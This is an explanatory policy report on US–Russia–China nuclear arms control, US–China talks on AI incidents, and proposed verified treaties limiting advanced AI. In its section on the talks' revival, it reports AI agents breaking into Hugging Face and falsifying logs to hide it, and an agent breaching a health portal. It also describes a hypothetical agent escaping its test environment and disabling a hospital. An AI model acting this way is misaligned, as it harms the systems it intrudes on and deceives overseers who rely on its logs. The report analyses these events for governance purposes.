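Russia has about 4,400 usable nuclear warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 620, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited by Kommersant. France has about 290 and Britain 225. News reports often give totals of more than 5,000 each for Russia and the United States because they include retired warheads awaiting dismantling. China's arsenal is growing fastest, and the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030.

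Two rivals can agree on equal numbers of warheads, but parity does not work among three. Perkovich explains that American officials think they must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, while Russia and China each need to deter only the United States and its allies. If Washington insists on having at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Moscow insists on having at least as many as Washington, both can get what they want only if China has none.

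Each government can feel outnumbered at present warhead levels. The United States has 3,700 usable warheads, while Russia and China together have 5,020. Russia has long wanted to count France and Britain, which would put the Western total at 4,215, close to its own 4,400. China has about one warhead for every six American ones.

An equal ceiling for the United States, Russia and China would not help much. If each could deploy 1,550 warheads, China could more than double its whole arsenal without breaking the limit, and the United States would face a combined 3,100 Russian and Chinese warheads. If all three cut their forces by half, China would keep 310 warheads. If a surprise attack then destroyed nine-tenths of those, China would have 31 left to fire through American missile defences, while Russia would have 220 after the same cut and attack. China's leaders therefore have a reason to reject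 proportional cuts even if they don't want an arms race.

China's traditional position is that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts first. It also says it would never be the first to use nuclear weapons. This position is weak because China's force is no longer so small and is expanding quickly. Perkovich thinks Beijing is expanding partly so that enough missiles would survive an American attack. But American planners see those missiles as a reason to build more of their own, and Russia would respond to that. He suggests testing China's interest with a trade between American missile defences and missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres. Such a trade would give Beijing something it wants, but it would require limits on defences, which Washington has refused since it left the ABM Treaty.

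### Why China stopped talking in 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for their first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. The Americans suggested practical steps to reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but China did not take them up. In July 2024 China announced that it had put further talks on hold because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

China's explanation that it halted the talks over Taiwan is probably sincere, since Beijing had stopped military talks over Taiwan before. It was also convenient, because China had shown little enthusiasm at the only meeting and lost little by ending the talks. China still warned the United States in advance when it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, two months after halting the talks.

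Trump raised the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, proposing that the three countries cap their warheads. He told reporters that Xi's response was very positive. The Chinese account did not confirm this and focused on a broader strategic understanding between the two presidents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

### The Shenzhen declaration

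Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Their declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and limits on international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

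The nuclear point gives no date for the dialogue, no number of weapons and no verification method. It does not mention the limits that had expired nine months earlier or nuclear testing, although the three governments had been accusing each other over testing.

The three governments described the meeting differently. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, and he later rated the summit 12 out of 10. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of a "new paradigm" in relations and said officials would continue to coordinate. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

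The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for nuclear limits, calls the nuclear pledge "useful but woefully insufficient". It points out that the three countries, with France and Britain, made the same statement about nuclear war in January 2022 and added a wish for eventual disarmament, which the new text leaves out. The five have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. Such statements alone are not much of a restraint, since Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the 2022 statement and later made nuclear threats.

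Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, complains that the text does not name any current war, including those in Ukraine and Iran. That is a fair criticism of a peace declaration, but it would not be a fair criticism of an agreement on nuclear danger, because rivals often have to leave out their other quarrels to get anything signed. The trouble in Shenzhen was that, with the quarrels left out, the leaders put almost nothing in the declaration.

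Two remarks outside the declaration may matter more. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's published comments did not repeat the condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. That morning, Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, the Chinese ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons. Trump said that would be hard for him. That cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 usable warheads, still nearly three times China's number. If Trump's account is accurate, Beijing has stated a condition for a freeze, which it did not do in 2023. But Xi may just have kept his comments short, and China has not confirmed the 2,000 figure.

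The Arms Control Association proposes that all five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles, while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. Satellites could verify much of the freeze on forces by monitoring silos, submarines and bombers. The promise about warheads would again require inspectors, because satellites can't count warheads. A freeze would also keep China at roughly its present disadvantage, so Beijing would probably demand American cuts in return.

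The new dialogue could start with an easier step, an agreement that the United States and China will notify each other before launching long-range missiles. The United States and Russia already do this under their 1988 agreement, and Russia and China signed a similar one in 2009, but Washington and Beijing have none. They could reach one without resolving the problem of parity or opening missile bases, and each could use its own sensors to check whether the other had given notice.

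## US–China talks on military AI and AI incidents

At their summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also talked about AI. Their governments had discussed its dangers on and off since 2023. By the end of the summit, the two governments had agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a spoken understanding about military decisions. Neither has published rules for carrying out any of these or a way to check compliance.

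### Woodside and Geneva

On 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi met at an estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco, and agreed that their officials would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times calls the meeting the first high-level US–China discussion of those dangers, and reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel.

The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't easily stop it. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on chips. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in this format under Biden.

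Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials suspected a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thought they were less preoccupied than the Americans with artificial general intelligence, usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese companies were mostly using AI in factories and other specific settings, so an uncontrollable general system seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubts this. He says China trails the United States because its laboratories lack computing power, not because it chose a different goal.

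The Chinese complaint about chips was partly relevant to the talks. If both countries had agreed to limit frontier AI development while American chip controls stayed in place, the American lead might have become permanent. A government that cares about relative gains would want to discuss that lead before restraint. But it would also have had little reason to bargain over a danger it didn't think was real.

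### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

Many press accounts overstate the scope of the official wording, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times, for example, reports an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders.

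Suppose an AI system misreads radar data and produces a false warning that 200 missiles will land in ten minutes. A president believes the warning and orders retaliation. A human controlled the decision, as the statement requires, but a software error still started a nuclear war.

The United States had already set itself a stricter rule. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. The word "informing" means the promise covers at least some of the work before the decision. The Lima statement therefore required nothing new of the United States. It was a bigger step for China. In May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to promise that humans would make such decisions, and neither had done so. China had also broken off nuclear arms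 talks that July over Taiwan.

Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and told Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He says they did not seem particularly interested.

### Why the talks revived

In the spring of 2026 the American company Anthropic developed Mythos, an AI model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by the model "to the point of despair".

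Mythos presented Chinese officials with a danger that was easier to believe in than loss of control, which they could regard as an American theory. A model that can break into banks and hospitals threatens China whether or not Chinese companies are trying to build one.

The accidents began in July, when nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

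Neither of these incidents involved China, but a similar one could. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

The US government quickly became more open to talks. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, saw almost no support for them among American policymakers, who thought the winner of the AI race would take everything. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. That would explain the American change of mind better than the Chinese one, since the side that is behind has more reason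 to fear that talks will preserve the gap.

### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal did not include chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The officials were in New York for trade talks, which China's commerce ministry later said had included the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent led the American side and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the other, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV.

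Xi visited Washington later that week. The two governments then announced the results in separate texts. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Dialogue | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
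| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | The same |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. The term does not appear in the Chinese text or in Xinhua's English report, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is mostly cosmetic, but it could become a problem when the two sides define an incident, because most people outside the US government use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human. Under that definition, a channel for superintelligence incidents would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

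The texts have the same omissions. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese official close to the negotiations gave a simple reason for this, that the two sides had run short of time and left the details for November. The account comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television. The article lists what remained to be settled:

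- what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and with what information
- what should happen if a government fails to report one

The last item is the most ambitious, since even the 1963 hotline carried no penalty for silence. Trump seemed to want less, saying at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

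### If an AI agent disabled a hospital

Chan told VOA that the channel would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment and locks the computers of a hospital in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to their patients' records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Chinese investigators trace the attack to servers in the United States, but cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or the American military is behind it.

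The US government can't explain the attack until it knows about it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. Even the company might not know at first that its AI was responsible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If a similar attack had shut down a hospital's computers, they would have been down for a week before the company knew of its likely role.

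A company that does know of an incident may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. California has tried to prevent this. Since January 2026, it has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But those reports go to state or local authorities, and a warning to Beijing would still have to pass quickly through the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could test cooperation with China while Washington moved more slowly. California might develop useful reporting rules this way, but it could not speak for the American military if Beijing suspected an attack.

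The governments also need a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests the trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under this rule, Washington would warn Beijing once it knew the agent had entered the hospital's network, perhaps before the computers locked. Under Chan's standard of serious harm, Washington would warn Beijing after the damage had occurred.

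The earlier trigger would produce many more warnings. If agents got into 1,000 foreign systems a year and did serious damage in three, Triolo's rule would produce 1,000 warnings and Chan's would produce three. Officials who have received 300 harmless warnings may be slow to act on the next one. A compromise could require a warning of any intrusion into a hospital, power grid or similar system, but of intrusions into other systems only if the agent does real harm.

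Someone then has to receive the warning. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Bessent and He are senior enough to call a president, but neither runs an agency that defends computer networks, and a warning meant for a hospital can't wait for the next round of trade talks. The official in Beijing must also be allowed to answer. In 2023, China declined the American defence secretary's call about its balloon even though the telephone line worked.

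Beijing might also disbelieve the message, since a government that had attacked the hospital on purpose could claim it was an accident. Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects a government to report every real accident, and to falsely claim an accident after 80% of deliberate attacks. After receiving a report, Beijing should still put the chance of a deliberate attack at about 26%.

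The report could include the agent's activity logs and working instructions for unlocking the computers. If Beijing thinks an honest government would always supply these and an attacker would do so only 10% of the time, its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack falls to about 4%.

That evidence is also the most sensitive. To help the hospital recover, the Americans may have to reveal the software flaw that the agent used. If American hospitals run the same software, Chinese intelligence could use the flaw against them until it is fixed. The logs might reveal how the company trains and tests its agents, and the Chinese hospital would have to describe its network to get useful help. The transparency–security trade-off affects even a simple warning. The two sides could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a short list of facts to share, such as when the agent entered, which addresses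 it used and how to stop it. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

A hospital in Ohio could be harder to help if the AI system disrupting it were a Chinese model running on private computers. Anyone can download many of the leading Chinese models and run them this way, and neither the developer nor the Chinese government can see what they do. If someone in a third country lost control of such a model, Beijing would have nothing to report. A US–China channel for AI incidents would therefore have to let Washington ask questions as well as receive warnings, and let Beijing answer that it does not know.

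American suspicion would make that answer hard to accept. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. This is wrong, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An official who believes Bessent's claim may treat an accident as an attack.

### The understanding in Shenzhen

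Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in a television interview on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met. He described its scope in several ways. He first said that people must be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI must not act on its own in "major military actions", and later spoke only of launching a major military operation.

If a human must be involved in every military decision, a sailor may have to approve each shot that a ship's automatic guns fire at an incoming missile. A rule that covers only the launch of a major operation could let a general approve an offensive and leave software to choose every target after that. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the administration has not explained which rule it means.

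China has not publicly confirmed even the loosest version of the understanding, and no written statement from the talks includes it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's report that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". According to Centrum.cz, the Chinese foreign ministry's readout used similar language and mentioned no limits on military systems. This wording doesn't contradict Bessent, but it gives Chinese officers no rule to follow.

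Beijing is willing to make some written statements about military AI. After talks on 25 November, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers published a statement supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations (UDN's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI*). A written promise to the United States about how the Chinese military makes decisions would constrain China more than this general statement, which commits it to little.

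Even a clear rule might not keep humans in control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an enemy. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations. If one officer must review every target and software proposes 200 an hour, the officer has 18 seconds for each, which is too little time to examine any of them seriously.

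The understanding does not appear to have changed American plans. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in military AI, according to Frudd, but Congress has not passed them.

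After the summit, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and he told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". At the summit, according to VOA, he had also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". These remarks are compatible if he wants a light arrangement with Beijing but no international regulator.

### The same week's chip controls

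On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. Bessent defended the restrictions in the interview where he announced the military understanding. He said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced China could buy with a licence, The Straits Times reported.

Jensen Huang's resignation as head of Nvidia made the week more awkward. He had just stepped down over a relationship with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. Trump said he did not raise the matter with Xi, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

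In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials answered American safety concerns by complaining about export controls, but in 2026 Xi discussed AI risks with Trump three days after new controls appeared. This is some evidence of compartmentalisation, but it is weaker because China also wanted a good summit for other reasons, including tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce.

The separation between the AI dialogue and the trade disputes is fragile because Bessent and He handle both. On a video call on 6 November, the Chinese side expressed "serious concern" about new American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). The arrangement has the advantage that both men have regular contact and direct access to their presidents. However, if trade talks collapse, they may also stop meeting to discuss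 AI incidents such as a runaway agent.

### The session due in November

The dialogue's next session was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN, but it is unconfirmed whether it took place. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the dialogue to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

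China quickly publicised other talks that week. A US–China working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting the next day, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports. But silence about the AI session would not prove that the two sides cancelled it. They may keep security talks more private or count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange.

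Relations had worsened by the start of December. On 30 November the United States warned American companies that China's business environment had deteriorated significantly. China called the warning a smear and has described the limits on renting computing power abroad as "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that Washington had also announced new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and that the trade truce was due to expire in January. Neither report mentions a newer agreement on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

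### How much the arrangement is worth

Supporters of dialogue make modest claims for it. LaRoche called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the realistic short-term goal is to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, though he thinks dialogue could still build some confidence.

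Critics can point out that neither government has given anything up. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. Remler raises a different concern, urging Washington to be realistic in its expectations. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Beijing has not won such concessions here, since the United States tightened its chip controls during the talks.

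The criticism applies much more strongly to the military understanding than to the incident channel. A satellite can't show whether a person or a program ordered an attack. Inspectors would have to examine the software and procedures of a rival's command system, which no military is likely to allow. Each side could also easily claim that a human was involved somewhere. As it stands, the understanding probably rules out only things that neither government wanted to do, such as letting a machine start a war without human approval. It might still give cautious officers an argument against removing people from smaller decisions, but only if both governments tell their forces what the rule is.

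An incident channel needs much less verification, for the same reason the 1963 hotline did, and it can be useful without either side giving up much. But it may not work yet. Each government can require its companies to report incidents and authorize trained staff to pass on warnings, without waiting for the other to do the same. The two governments could then test the channel with a simulated incident, such as the one at the Chengdu hospital. The channel will have succeeded where the military telephone line failed in 2023 if Beijing answers a real warning during a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

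## Proposals for verified limits on advanced AI

The US–China arrangements of 2026 leave both countries free to build AI systems as powerful as they can. Some researchers want the two governments to limit development itself and let inspectors check compliance. The main draft treaty of this kind appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It was published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues concede that governments currently lack the political will to adopt the treaty, but the draft is still worth studying because it shows what a strict limit would require.

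### What the draft treaty forbids

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict an AI system's abilities before it exists, so the detailed rules limit training instead. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Developers measure the amount of training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

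| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who check the code and data |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without permission |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |

The main cap is low. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the cap by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, and officials could allow exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

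The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, let developers train it across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the governing council, and each would have a veto. A technical body would run the system from day to day. In an emergency its director could change the thresholds for 30 days without asking the council.

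### Counting chips

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of these chips and their locations, and would then update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely.

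Monitors would also track new chips from the factory, which is easier than it sounds because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Taiwan could hardly sign as a state because China claims it. The draft suggests following the model of Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the NPT.

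The next table shows why large data centres are the easiest part of the problem. The times and the chances of detection come from Scher and colleagues. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and exclude cooling.

| H100s | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can outsiders find them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | About 3 hours | Yes, they are hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably |
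| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Increasingly difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Very difficult |

Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and waste heat of the largest sites. Sales records help find smaller sites, but by the draft's estimate, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. The draft's timetable allows two years to find the smallest clusters it covers, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days.

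### What monitors would struggle to see

Monitors who find a data centre still have to establish what its chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model, which the treaty might forbid, or run an existing one, which it allows. They could measure the site's power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the declared computations to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because current training methods move far more data between chips than running a finished model does. If none of this gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

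Chips might eventually report their own use securely, without inspectors nearby. Scher and colleagues think that reliable versions are two to five years away.

Another problem is that a group of 16 chips is small enough to escape the register, yet 63 such groups have as much computing power as a single cluster of 1,000. With present methods, ordinary internet connections are too slow for the groups to work together efficiently. The draft forbids both linking such groups and the research that would make linking them practical, but a government would have to learn of a violation before stopping it.

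Better algorithms are the hardest problem, because they let a developer do more with the same chips. Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect today and algorithms become three times more efficient each year. After two years, a developer who stays under the cap can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP when the cap began, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, the figure is 3.6 × 10^25, more than the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

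The unmonitored group of 16 chips initially needs two years to reach the cap. After two years of progress, it could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days at the slower rate or 20 days at the faster one. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 or 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively.

These rates are uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues for the threefold rate. Ho's team studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to an annual improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. A sixfold rate is slightly above that range and therefore pessimistic, though AI systems that help with research could make it realistic. Progress is also uneven. Ho's team attributes a 7.2-fold reduction in the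 computing needed to a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models.

The treaty's research ban should slow this progress, but nobody knows by how much. A few people with ordinary computers might make an important discovery, and satellites cannot detect their work. The cap on computing therefore depends on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

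### Violations and outsiders

A government accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation were unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

A serious flaw in this procedure is that the council must approve each visit unanimously. If the United States suspected a site in China, China could veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft cites as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this flaw by letting both powers rely on their own intelligence. A veto would also look suspicious, but the United States had only suspicions about Sverdlovsk for years.

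Penalties begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips and sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to state publicly what would make it stop, and the council would review the attack. The other members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression. This promise is hard to believe if the target has nuclear weapons, and it would be dangerous to rely on.

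The treaty would also put pressure on countries that refuse to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country might need a couple of years. Members would therefore normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, which could also face sanctions or attack. Countries that joined could buy chips and use them under supervision.

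A member could withdraw with a year's notice, compared with three months under the NPT. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. This addresses breakout in theory, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

### Looser limits

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system closer to the one for nuclear non-proliferation. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of its most advanced AI companies, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Companies could still train very large models, but they would have to notify their government and perhaps get its approval. The plan would preserve more of AI's benefits than the draft treaty, but it depends on regulators recognising a dangerous model in time.

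Belfield's proposal would start from American export controls. The United States and its allies would develop the most advanced systems together, leaving agreements with adversaries until the project's final phase. China is unlikely to regard that as a shared restraint.

A regime modelled on New START would instead give the two powers equal ceilings, perhaps on advanced chips, with regular data exchanges and a quota of inspections. Equality would be hard to arrange because China has much less computing power. A ceiling near China's level would force the United States to give up most of its advantage, while one near the American level would let China keep building. Counting chips would also not show what they are used for, just as counting missile launchers does not show what they carry. A single hidden AI project might matter a great deal, whereas a few hidden warheads would have mattered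 little under New START.

Some people in the industry want to slow development without first agreeing on a cap. An employees' letter in July 2026 called for a slower pace. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

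Outside evaluators could start work without a treaty, and they might teach governments how to inspect an AI company without taking its secrets. But they would not by themselves show the United States or China what the other's companies were doing. Coordinating the pace of AI development between the two countries would raise most of the draft treaty's verification problems.

### Deterrence by sabotage

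In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of restraint without a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe it as a system in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. If each side expects the other to disable its data centres, neither gains by trying to get far ahead.

Deterrence through the threat of sabotage requires no signatures or inspectors, but it does require information. A government would have to know when its rival was close to a dangerous system and where to strike. The deterrent would fail if the government waited too long, and a mistaken strike might start a war over an ordinary commercial data centre. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows a visible attack, this kind of sabotage has to come before the event it is meant to prevent.

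The draft treaty would give its members better information, but it would also make sabotage easier. It would require chips to be gathered at known addresses, partly so that other countries could disable them if a member cheated. A government that complied would therefore be giving its rival a list of targets. This is an unusually direct form of the transparency–security trade-off, and it would worry whichever country felt more vulnerable to cyberattacks or bombing.

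### Objections from Washington and Beijing

American officials worry about losing their lead. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, The Straits Times reported. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty, but think a race to superintelligence is worse.

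In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. They argue that haste makes several disasters more likely, including loss of control and a preventive war by the side that is behind, and they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Supporters of a race see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but it becomes an assurance game if the risks are large enough.

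Their argument is strong if leaders accept that the risks are real, but that is in dispute. They concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, though they think each side can influence the other. An American official who believes China will race regardless has no reason to accept their conclusion.

Chinese officials may fear that limits would keep China in second place. A nuclear precedent is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, concluded that Moscow rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing already distrusts American controls on computing. After Washington restricted remote access to chips in November 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the United States was stretching the idea of national security too far and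 breaking understandings between the two countries, according to Voice of America's Ukrainian service.

The draft offers China more than the Baruch Plan offered the Soviet Union. China would have the same veto as the United States, and members could normally buy AI chips from each other, which would reverse much of current American policy. But the United States could still block sales of chipmaking equipment, and China would have to accept that the best existing models were American. The American and Chinese objections partly contradict each other, since a freeze that left those models in use would preserve some of the lead Washington fears losing. Even so, each government could believe the treaty favoured the other.

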